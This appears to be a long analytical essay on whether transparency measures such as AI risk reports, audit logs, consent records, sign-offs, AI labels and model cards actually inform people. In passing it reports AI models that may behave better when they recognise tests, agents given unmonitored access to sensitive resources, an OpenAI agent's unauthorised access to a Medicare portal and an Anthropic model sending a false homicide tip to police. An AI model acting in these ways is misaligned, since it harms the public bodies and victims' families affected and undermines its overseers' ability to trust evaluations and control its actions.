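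The section also lists limitations that are much more informative than "may produce errors". Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This matters because a model might behave better than usual when it recognises a test. The report would probably score highly on a checklist covering claims, evidence and limitations.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

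These judgements are compatible because the reviewers relied on a different reason. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Someone who hears only that Anthropic rated the risk as low and METR agreed will be right about those models, but won't know that the conclusion might not hold for more capable ones.

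Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without them, even a member of the public who understood every page of the public report could have formed too favourable a view.

METR's review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR published these terms alongside its findings so readers could take them into account.

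### Experts as intermediaries

Defenders of technical documentation can reply that most people would never read it, just as few airline passengers study maintenance records, and that experts read it and pass on what matters. The householder could benefit from a card she never saw if the insurer's buyer noticed that nobody had tested the model on basement flats and refused to use it for those homes.

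METR's earlier work gives this reply some support. In May 2026, METR found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report, on AI that automates research, did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR later updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. An expert reader can thus get a document corrected for other readers, which a check for empty fields would not have done.

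However, the public may be less able to check an expert's conclusion when the expert has seen more private data. In November 2026 METR published two further documents based on extensive access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

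Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers what is missing, but they still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The October review had no redactions, but it was based on less evidence.

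Most people will hear about such a report from journalists or commentators, who have to choose what to include. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most coverage of the August report led with the rise in Anthropic's misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web thought the more serious disclosure was that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not run on a large set of contractors' conversations for eleven months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covered more of the report, including an incident in which AI agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

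A person's idea of what Anthropic had disclosed would depend heavily on which account they read. Each of these items came from the report, but any account of 186 pages has to be selective. Experts also need a reason to read the document. A leading developer's risk report attracts specialist reviewers and the press, but the model card for a small company's claims model may have no reader except the insurer's compliance officer, who might check only that the fields are filled in.

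Experts who read the model card can help the householder most before the insurer buys the model or while it is deciding how to use it. Once the insurer has rejected her claim, an expert could tell her from the card that the model wrongly rejects 9 percent of valid flood claims, but she would need a record of what happened in her case to find out whether hers is one of them.

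## Audit logs, consent records and sign-offs

The insurer may already have a record of what happened in the householder's case. Suppose its file on her flood claim contains these entries:

- 09:14:02: Model recommends rejection (score 0.81)
- Customer consents to automated processing: yes
- 09:14:05: Claims handler 27 approves rejection

The first entry comes from an audit log. The second is a *consent record*, which an organisation keeps as proof that a person agreed to something. The third is a *sign-off*, an approval that is supposed to mean a responsible person has reviewed the decision.

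| Record | What people take it to prove | What software can check | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | What happened | Entries are complete, in order and unaltered | Nobody told the affected person |
| Consent record | The person agreed | A "yes" is on file, with a date | The person never chose |
| Sign-off | Somebody reviewed the decision | An authorised account approved it | The reviewer did not read the file |

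All three entries could pass a software check even if the insurer had ticked the consent box for the householder, the handler had approved the rejection after three seconds without opening her photographs, and she never knew that a model had scored her claim.

### Privacy policies written for browsers

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), published by the World Wide Web Consortium in 2002, was an early large-scale example of this problem on the web. The standard let websites describe their privacy practices in code. People could choose a privacy setting once and their browser would check each site's policy against it, so hardly anyone would have to read a privacy policy again.

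A site could send a *compact policy* along with a cookie, the small file that lets a site recognise a returning visitor. Compact policies consisted of short codes, such as FIN for financial information and TEL for telemarketing. By default, Internet Explorer blocked a cookie from an outside company, such as an advertiser, if it came without a compact policy or with one that described unsatisfactory practices. Sites therefore needed an acceptable policy to keep their cookies working, whether or not the policy was true.

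For *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 web addresses. Their software checked the policies for invalid codes, missing required codes and contradictory codes. It found at least one error in 11,176 policies, or 34 percent. By default, Internet Explorer accepted the cookies that came with 98 percent of these faulty policies.

The browser searched only for combinations of codes that Microsoft considered unsatisfactory. It ignored codes it did not recognise and did not check for the required ones. Under P3P's rules, leaving out a code meant that the site did not engage in that practice, so a nearly empty policy looked better than an honest one. Amazon's policy consisted of the meaningless code "AMZN". Facebook's was "HONK" and, a year later, "DSP LAW", which concerns how to settle disputes and does not mention data.

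Some errors were innocent, such as swapped letters, and six hosting domains accounted for 40 percent of the faulty policies. But Leon and colleagues concluded that most errors came from site administrators trying to avoid the cookie filter. Microsoft's support site recommended an invalid policy as a workaround for a browser problem, and the researchers found it 2,756 times.

A stricter browser would have rejected AMZN, but it would have accepted another policy, which had no detectable errors and which administrators had copied from a technical blog. This policy appeared 4,360 times. The researchers looked up 30 of the sites that used it. Fifteen had no privacy policy that a person could read, and none of the others had one that properly matched the code. Software could check whether the codes were consistent with each other but not whether they described what the site did with people's data.

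Outside certification did not prevent errors either. Of 391 sites with both a compact policy and a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe, 134 had errors in the compact policy.

Cranor (2002), one of P3P's designers, objected to a proposal that sites send a policy that would pass the filter, plus an extra code that "basically means 'just kidding.'" Under the standard, an unknown code did not change a policy's meaning, so the site would still be promising what the rest of the policy said. Regulators from several countries agreed that consumers could rely on such promises, but by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had not taken action against anyone for a deceptive machine-readable policy. The World Wide Web Consortium retired P3P in 2018.

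### The consent string

European law, by contrast, requires most sites to ask people before tracking them. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Many sites ask for it with banners from specialist companies. The trade body IAB Europe created the Transparency and Consent Framework so that advertisers could find out what each visitor answered. LINC's *Not every cookie banner respects the user’s choice*, an interview published by the French data protection authority, explains the system in plain words.

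When a visitor makes a choice, the banner's software writes a *consent string*, a compact code that advertising companies can read. Each purpose, such as showing personalised ads, has a 1 for yes or a 0 for no, and so does each company. If pᵢ is the answer for purpose i and vⱼ the answer for company j, the company may rely on consent for that purpose only if

pᵢ = vⱼ = 1

The string also records the date and which company supplied the banner. Software can decode it instantly and confirm that it follows the format, but it can't check whether a person clicked anything, because the banner's own software writes the 1s.

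In 2019 Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos compared the choices visitors made on cookie banners with what the banners recorded. Techdirt's *Guess What?* reports that they found 1,426 sites using the consent framework and examined 560 closely. They found at least one suspected violation of European privacy law on 305 of the 560 sites, or 54 percent.

That figure includes banners with pre-ticked boxes or no way to refuse, so it is not the share of sites that invented consent. The clearest cases were 141 sites that registered a "yes" before the visitor chose and 27 that stored a "yes" after the visitor refused. An advertiser reading any of these strings would have seen a correctly formatted record of consent.

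IAB Europe has since replaced the version they tested, but newer research found related problems with withdrawing consent. *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (2024) examined popular websites and found that 20.5 percent made withdrawing consent harder than giving it, and 57.5 percent did not delete their cookies after a withdrawal. Of 281 sites using the framework, 22 still recorded positive consent after users had withdrawn it.

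European authorities have also objected to the information in consent banners. In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000, partly because this information was too generic and vague for users to understand what would happen to their data. Even users who did click to accept would not have given informed consent.

IAB Europe challenged the decision. In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a consent string is personal data if someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address, and that IAB Europe could share legal responsibility for it. In May 2025 a Brussels court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the main violations and kept the fine. It held IAB Europe jointly responsible for how the framework records people's preferences, though not for what advertising companies later do with their data. These rulings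 make it harder for the designer of a record to blame only the sites that use it, but they aren't evidence that people now understand the banners.

### Doctors who approved rejections in batches

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of the company's doctors had signed the denial letter.

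In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how Cigna produced such letters. Its PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compared each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay. The software flagged mismatches, and doctors then approved the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system had approved, so these figures do not show what share it denied.

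Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent would. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his medical records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the blood test, and the company paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and rejected the claim that its doctors denied requests without examining them. It said its PxDx system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and affected only who paid, since patients had already received the care. *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, from The Cigna Group, describes PxDx as a simple process and the story as "riddled with factual errors".

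In its part of a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says its doctors could look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It also says its letters gave patients the specific reason for the denial and explained how to appeal.

If Cigna's policy covers a test only for certain diagnosis codes, a doctor may need very little time to see that the code on a claim isn't one of them. But then the doctor's approval adds almost nothing to the software's comparison of the codes. A patient who sees a doctor's signature under the words "not medically necessary" is likely to assume that the doctor considered the patient's medical situation, not just a code.

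Several patients sued Cigna in 2023, and on 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed. Their plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its algorithm met this requirement because its doctors operated it. Drozd rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025).

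The judge ruled on whether the patients had a plausible case, not on what Cigna's doctors did. He let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. He dismissed their main claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment.

Drozd also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not processed their claims. Even people willing to sue apparently could not tell from what Cigna had sent them whether the algorithm was involved.

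The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that another plaintiff dropped out in August 2026, leaving two. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the stipulation, the two sides proposed that the patients ask in October to represent a wider class and that arguments on that request continue until March 2027. The trial date is 30 November 2027. More than three years after ProPublica's report, no court has decided whether the doctors' sign-offs were real reviews.

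### What the AI Act requires for decisions about people

The EU AI Act separates recording a decision from telling people about it and explaining it. Its main duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI for hiring, education and credit assessment.

| Duty | What the Act requires | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system records events automatically, and the provider and deployer generally keep the logs they control for at least six months | The companies, and authorities that request the logs |
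| Notice (Article 26) | The deployer tells people that it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them | The affected person |
| Explanation (Article 86) | The deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision | An affected person who asks, if the decision has serious enough effects |

A perfect log satisfies the duty to keep logs, but not the duties to notify people and explain decisions. The Act does not give affected people a general right to read the log, although they may be able to get their own personal data from it under data protection law. A job applicant who receives a notice learns that an AI system helped assess her application, but not why the employer rejected her. She should learn more from an explanation, but she has to ask for it, and she is unlikely to ask if the employer never sent the notice.

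The Act also requires some sign-offs to go in the log. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the log must name the people who verified each result. An investigator could use the log to find out who confirmed a match, but it would be harder to tell whether that person compared the two faces carefully or just clicked "confirm". Very short intervals between approvals would be a warning sign.

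These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to National Law Review (2026), an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment. Leaseurope (2026), which represents the European leasing industry, gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products.

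Although Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties on logs and notices, it also covers only high-risk systems, so people probably can't rely on it until the rules for classifying those systems apply. For the next year, then, the Act does more to inform Europeans when AI made a picture, which Article 50 already covers, than when AI helped reject their job application.

The householder may have to rely on other laws even after 2027, because the Act's high-risk list includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not AI that processes home insurance claims. If she lives in the EU, data protection law gives her a right to meaningful information about the logic behind a significant decision that software makes alone.

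The three-second sign-off could then work against her, because the insurer might argue that a human made the decision. European data protection authorities say that token human involvement does not count. But to show that the handler's involvement was token, she would need the times of the two entries, which are in the insurer's log.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

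The audit centres on an *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = (selection rate for a group) / (selection rate for the most-selected group)

If a tool selects 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, the rates are 40 and 30 percent, and the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and still comply. A rejected woman could use this figure to ask questions about the tool, but she could not learn from it why she was rejected or whether she would have got the job under a fairer system.

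*Null Compliance* (2024) examined what job seekers could find in practice. Its 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 (4.6 percent) and notices from 13 (3.3 percent).

The study calls its result for the other employers "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean that an employer has broken the law or that the law doesn't apply. Some may not use such tools at all. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and it lets each employer decide whether its own tool does. An employer can reason that its recruiters make the real decisions, so it has nothing to publish. That reasoning is wrong if the recruiters simply approve the tool's ranking, but a job seeker can't tell from the employer's website whether they do.

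The city's own checks were not much more informative. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the department found one case of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's team found 17.

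These were potential breaches at a small number of companies, so they do not give a reliable rate for the whole city. But the two teams reviewed the same companies, and such a large difference suggests that the department was missing most of the problems. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list limited proactive enforcement among the other findings. As with hidden marks on AI pictures, people who were never told have little reason to complain.

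The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement should produce more audits and notices, but would not by itself make the audits useful to the candidates who read them.

### Two incidents and the people who heard about them late

Logs can also help an organisation discover that an AI system has done something wrong, but the people affected then depend on somebody reading the records and telling them. In the summer of 2026, AI systems from two leading developers took unauthorised or false actions on public bodies' websites, and each developer took nearly three months to tell the public body concerned.

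| | Medicare statistics portal, Australia | Police tip site, Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Date of the incident | 18 June | 18 July |
| Date the developer notified the public body | 10 September | 7 October |
| Delay | 84 days | 81 days |

In the Australian case, OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation work, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It could not have warned anyone for about eight weeks because it did not know about the activity. It then waited nearly four more weeks before emailing a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments.

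*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) also describes delays on the government's side. Services Australia read OpenAI's email on 11 September, the day after it was sent. It notified the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. An auditor checking only whether OpenAI had notified Services Australia would find the email and could mark the check as passed, although nobody at Services Australia contacted OpenAI about it for 12 days.

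OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An early warning may be incomplete or wrong, but the agency could not check its own systems until it knew there was something to look for. Kobie (2026) reported on 24 September, in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure had taken "way too long".

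EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence of access to individual patient or client records. If that finding is right, there may have been no particular patients to notify. But members of the public who wanted reassurance had to rely at first on a review by the company responsible for the incident.

In Philadelphia, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a police website. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). By then the tip had been in the police's own system since July, marked as spam, but they had no reason to know that an AI model had written it.

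Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police department called the delay "unacceptable" and said its cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Anthropic sent its notice to the department, so a victim's family would learn about the false tip only if the police or the press told them.

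## What transparency should be measured against

The result of a transparency audit depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor who asked whether Anthropic had told the Philadelphia police about the false tip would record a pass, but one who asked whether the victim's family had heard about it might record a failure.

### Eight yardsticks

Transparency could be measured against at least eight standards. Each measures something worth knowing, but an organisation can also do well on any of them without leaving anyone better informed or better off.

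| Yardstick | What it captures | How to satisfy it emptily | What it costs to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The mark, label or document exists | Write "may produce errors" in the required field | Very little, because software can check millions of files |
| Technical robustness | The mark survives copying, editing and attack | Test only the edits that the mark is known to survive | Laboratory work, repeated as attacks change |
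| Exposure | The signal appeared where the person could see it | Count a label that was on screen for half a second | Platform data or eye-tracking |
| Comprehension | The person can say what the signal does and does not establish | Ask easy questions | About 20 interviews, or a survey of several hundred people |
| Trust | The person has more confidence in the content or its source | Make an unreliable source look reliable | A short survey |
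| Discernment | The person believes true items more often than false ones | Choose test items that suit the label | An experiment with many people and carefully checked items |
| Better decisions | The person makes a better choice | Define "better" as the choice the organisation prefers | A field experiment |
| Ability to contest | The person can find a mistake and get it corrected | Offer an appeal form and treat few appeals as few mistakes | Months of following cases, with independent review |

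Regulators and companies like to measure presence and robustness partly because they can do so without finding and questioning readers. Providers that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to testing their marking and detection tools before they put a system on the market, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. They can use internal benchmarks alongside industry best practice, so they could choose convenient tests. Schmitt and colleagues pointed out in March 2026 that Article 50(2) has no measurable definition of "effective", "interoperable", "robust" or "reliable". Fábrega and colleagues argue that independent assessment can be critical to ensuring these tools work.

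A robust mark is worth having because people can't learn anything from a mark that disappears. But robustness only sets an upper limit on how many people the mark could help.

Measuring whether people see a label comes closer to measuring what they understand, but people can see a label and still learn nothing from it. Tech Policy Press' *AI disclosure labels risk becoming digital background noise* describes how people tune out labels they see constantly and rarely relearn what a label means when its wording changes between platforms. It also notes that an icon without text may be useless to someone who relies on a screen reader.

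Trust is easy to measure, but higher trust can be a bad result, such as when the content is fake. In the three-country experiment by Trattner and colleagues, credentials raised trust in news outlets, but the experiment included no fake pictures that people should have trusted less.

The quality of people's decisions is a noisy measure of whether a signal informed them. A driver could read the AI label on the flood picture, correctly conclude that the picture is not evidence, and still make a bad choice by setting off down a street that really is flooded. Another driver might ignore the label, stay at home, and be right by luck. Researchers need many participants to separate the effect of the label from such accidents, and somebody has to decide which choice was better.

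The ability to contest a decision matters most to the householder whose insurer rejected her claim. The share of wrong decisions that get corrected is a more useful measure of this than the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose an insurer wrongly rejects 100 claims, 20 of those customers appeal and 18 win. The appeal success rate is 90 percent, but the insurer has corrected only 18 percent of its mistakes. Companies rarely know the share of mistakes they correct, because an independent reviewer would have to examine rejected claims that nobody appealed.

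The right measure of a signal depends on its purpose. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, separates three aims for AI labels: transparency, better judgement and user empowerment. Comprehension is enough for a person choosing an illustration who wants to know whether AI made it. The members of the group chat need discernment, because they have to decide what to believe about the town. To empower users, AlgoSoc wants labels to come with options for user control. It argues that a generic "AI-generated" label often fails even at basic transparency, because people can misunderstand how the content was made.

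### Losses along the chain

Results for presence and comprehension can differ widely, because some people are lost at each step between the marking of a picture and a reader's understanding of the label. Suppose a company marks all its pictures correctly and people post them on social media. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms labelled 61 percent of test uploads. Suppose also, using invented rates, that 40 percent of people who are shown a label notice it and 50 percent of those understand it.

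If L means that the picture has a label, N that the viewer notices it and U that the viewer understands it, then

P(L, N and U) = P(L) × P(N | L) × P(U | L and N) = 0.61 × 0.40 × 0.50 ≈ 0.12

The vertical line means "given that". About 12 viewers in 100 understand the label, although every picture had a perfect mark. An auditor would report 100 percent after checking only the marks, or 61 percent after checking only the labels.

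The same invented rates can show where an improvement would help most.

| Improvement | Viewers in 100 who understand the label |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Platforms label every picture | 20 |
| Everyone who is shown a label notices it | 31 |
| Everyone who notices a label understands it | 24 |

With these rates, perfect labelling would help less than making sure everyone notices the existing labels. Different rates could reverse this, so a regulator would need measured rates for every step before deciding what to fix.

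Each rate must also describe only the people who got through the step before. Suppose half of all viewers would understand the label if an interviewer pointed it out, but 80 percent of those who notice it unprompted understand it, because they already know more about AI. The calculation should then use 80 percent, which gives about 20 viewers in 100 instead of 12. A survey that shows everyone the label and asks what it means can't supply the 80 percent figure.

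The 61 percent is also a share of uploads, not of views, so it doesn't reflect how many people see each upload. One unlabelled video watched by millions could reach more people than thousands of labelled ones that hardly anyone sees.

### Telling true from false

A viewer who gets through all these steps understands the label, but may still be no better at judging which images to believe. The simplest measure of discernment is

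discernment = share of true images believed − share of false images believed

Here an image is "true" if it shows what the post claims. Suppose that, without labels, people believe 60 percent of true images and 40 percent of false ones. Designers then test two labels, A and B.

| | True images believed | False images believed | Difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0.51 |
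| Label A | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 0.52 |
| Label B | 70% | 25% | 45 points | 1.20 |

Labels A and B both raise belief in true images by ten points, so they would look equally effective in a study that tested only true images. But label A also raises belief in false images by ten points, so only label B helps people tell true images from false ones.

The last column gives d′, the statistic from signal detection theory that Höltervennhoff and colleagues used. In that theory, the share of true images that people believe is the *hit rate*, and the share of false ones they believe is the *false-alarm rate*. For label B, d′ is z(0.70) − z(0.25) = 0.524 − (−0.674) ≈ 1.20, where z is again a position on a bell curve.

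The theory assumes that each image seems more or less convincing to a viewer, and that the viewer believes every image above some threshold. True images seem more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap. The d′ score is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The threshold is a separate quantity:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

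A negative c means the viewer tends to believe images, and a positive c means the opposite. It is 0 without a label, −0.26 with label A and 0.08 with label B. Label A therefore made people more willing to believe images in general, but it barely changed their ability to tell them apart.

The simple difference and d′ can move in opposite directions. If belief rose to 97 percent for true images and 80 percent for false ones, the difference would fall from 20 points to 17, but d′ would double to about 1.04. The difference is easier to explain and counts errors directly, while d′ depends on the assumption about bell curves. Researchers should publish both belief rates so readers can calculate either measure.

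The number of mistakes people make depends on how many false images there are, but neither measure does. The table shows the share of images that people would judge correctly in three feeds.

| Share of images that are false | No label | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 68% | 70.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 72.5% |
| 90% | 60% | 52% | 74.5% |

Label A helps in a feed where nearly everything is true, because most of people's mistakes there come from doubting true content. This is the best argument for measuring transparency by trust, and it could apply to a reliable newspaper's website. In a feed full of fabricated war footage, the same label would make people wrong more often. Label B helps in all three feeds, so it can be useful even when nobody knows in advance how much of the content is false.

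A discernment score can still be misleadingly high if researchers choose the wrong images. If every false claim in a test comes with an AI-made picture and every true one with a photograph, a label that leads people to reject all AI pictures will score very well. But that label would also lead people to reject the council's AI picture of a real flood, and it wouldn't help them spot an old photograph with a false caption. A fair test includes true and false claims with both kinds of picture, as in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, where AI labels slightly lowered d′.

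### Disclosure and communication

Comprehension and discernment are reasonable measures of transparency only if transparency is supposed to help readers. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for many years that it should. She begins her essay *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* by noting that many British institutions had spent fifteen years under new transparency requirements, yet people apparently trusted them less than before. She did not assume that transparency had caused the decline, and she asked whether the evidence of a decline might be misleading.

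Her main argument doesn't depend on trust having fallen. It can be set out in four steps:

1. An organisation discloses information by making it available, which it can do without any audience.
2. It communicates only if the people it is addressing can follow the information and have some way of assessing it.
3. To place their trust well, people need information they can follow and assess.
4. Disclosure alone is therefore not enough to help people place their trust well.

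A watermark with a private detector is an extreme case of disclosure without communication. The company has put the information into the picture, but the members of the group chat can't read or assess it. Signed metadata is better because anyone with a validator can read it, but someone who takes "trusted" as a judgment of the picture has misunderstood the message.

O'Neill's *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication* treats communication as having to meet technical, ethical and epistemic (knowledge-related) requirements. Software checks cover some of the technical requirements. Falling Walls' *How Intelligent Accountability Can Stop Bureaucratic Excess and Improve Governance* summarises a talk in which she called for standards of communication that are more relevant than those a focus on transparency usually demands.

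O'Neill also thinks compulsory disclosure can make people less honest. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, she warned that people who know everything they write will become public "may massage the truth" or write bland, uninformative reports. An entry such as "may produce errors" is uninformative in this way, since it is true and safe to publish but useless to a buyer.

Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) that experts who must justify themselves to the public may start to act only on reasons the public can understand, even when their expertise gives them better ones. For example, an insurer's model developers might choose a test that is easy to explain over one that finds more mistakes. This is a problem with making every disclosure simple enough for everybody.

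Under O'Neill's argument, a signal can be complex if its intended audience can follow and assess it, as with an audit log that investigators can understand and evaluate. An organisation must therefore decide whom each signal is for and then find out whether those people can use it. The argument doesn't settle whether they must always include the affected person.

### The case for testing intermediaries

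Many researchers who study disclosure think it can work even if most people never read what is disclosed. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) argued that rules requiring companies to publish facts about their products and practices succeed when people use the information in their everyday decisions and the companies change their behaviour in response. Those users can include campaign groups, journalists and others who act for the public.

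Disclosure can help people who don't read it. When US rules made manufacturers list trans fat on food labels from 2006, many removed it from their products, which also benefited shoppers who never looked at a label. An insurer that had to publish how often its model wrongly rejected claims might likewise fix the model out of embarrassment, which would help householders even if they understood nothing about it.

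The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) went further in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, arguing that laws requiring disclosure to individuals routinely fail because people face far too many disclosures and lack the time and knowledge to use them. Simplifying each document doesn't solve this, because people still face too many of them. People generally want advice rather than data, and they get that advice from friends, reviewers and professionals.

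Someone who saw 200 pictures a day and spent ten seconds on the Content Credentials record for each would need about 33 minutes a day. Almost nobody would do that, however clear the records were, so it makes sense for software and fact-checkers to do most of the checking.

On this view, a fair test of a watermark is whether platforms and fact-checkers can use it, and a fair test of a model card is whether it leads the insurer's buyer to choose well. That is right for signals addressed to those professionals, but using only these tests raises three problems.

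Intermediaries may have different interests from the people they are supposed to protect. The insurer's buyer could read a model card carefully and choose the model that rejects the most claims.

An intermediary also usually has to tell somebody what it has found. When a platform reads an invisible watermark and labels the picture, viewers still have to notice and understand the label, so O'Neill's distinction between disclosure and communication applies to the label.

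Evidence that disclosure has improved people's lives is hard to get, even in famous cases. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent, and the case became a standard example of disclosure that works. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it with better data and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grading began. Illness then fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, so the drop in Los Angeles probably happened because the outbreak ended.

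A signal that reaches people through intermediaries should therefore still be judged by whether it helps those people. An organisation that relies on intermediaries should measure what happens to the people affected, such as how many of the insurer's mistakes get corrected. If it gives a notice directly to individuals, as with an AI label, it should check whether they understand it.

### How the EU tests medicine leaflets

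Regulators already require this kind of test for the leaflets in medicine packets. Directive 2001/83/EC requires companies to consult the kinds of patients a medicine is meant for, to make sure its leaflet is "legible, clear and easy to use". The requirement covers medicines authorised since 30 October 2005. Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's medicines agency, explains in the presentation *User test* that the people in a test must find the information, understand it and act on it.

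The EU's guideline on readability sets out one method, which companies can replace with another if they can justify it:

1. The company decides which points matter most for using the medicine safely and writes about 12 to 15 questions on them, with the correct answers.
2. It tries the questions on a few people in a pilot.
3. An interviewer gives each participant a realistic mock-up of the leaflet and asks the questions aloud, in a different order from the leaflet.
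4. The participant finds each piece of information and explains it in their own words.
5. The company improves the leaflet if people have trouble, then tests it again until it has satisfactory results from two groups of ten.

Doctors, nurses and pharmacists may not take part in readability tests, and companies should try to include people who find written information difficult. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Readability testing and bridging* advises interviewers to time each answer, and notes that testers often count information as not found if finding it takes more than two minutes.

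A leaflet passes if 90 percent of participants find the information and 90 percent of those understand it. That is 81 percent overall, which works out at 16 correct answers from 20 people. The leaflet has to reach this mark on every question, so a good result on how to store the tablets can't make up for a bad one on overdoses. The mark has spread beyond Europe to Australia, where *Developing standards for labelling dispensed medicines* (2021), from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, calls it the "user testing industry standard". The guideline dates from 2009, and Croatia's medicines agency, HALMED, still listed it as a reference in its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026).

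The EU also has official templates for leaflets, with the required headings in the right order, but companies that use them must still consult patients. European medicines law thus distinguishes between a correctly completed form and an understandable leaflet, a distinction that most checks on model cards don't make.

Twenty people are too few to give a precise result. If only 70 percent of patients could find and understand a particular warning, a group of 20 would still reach the pass mark of 16 correct answers about 24 percent of the time. If the true figure were 80 percent, the leaflet would fail on that question about 37 percent of the time. A leaflet that was poor throughout would almost certainly fail on at least one question, so the main risk is that one badly explained point gets through.

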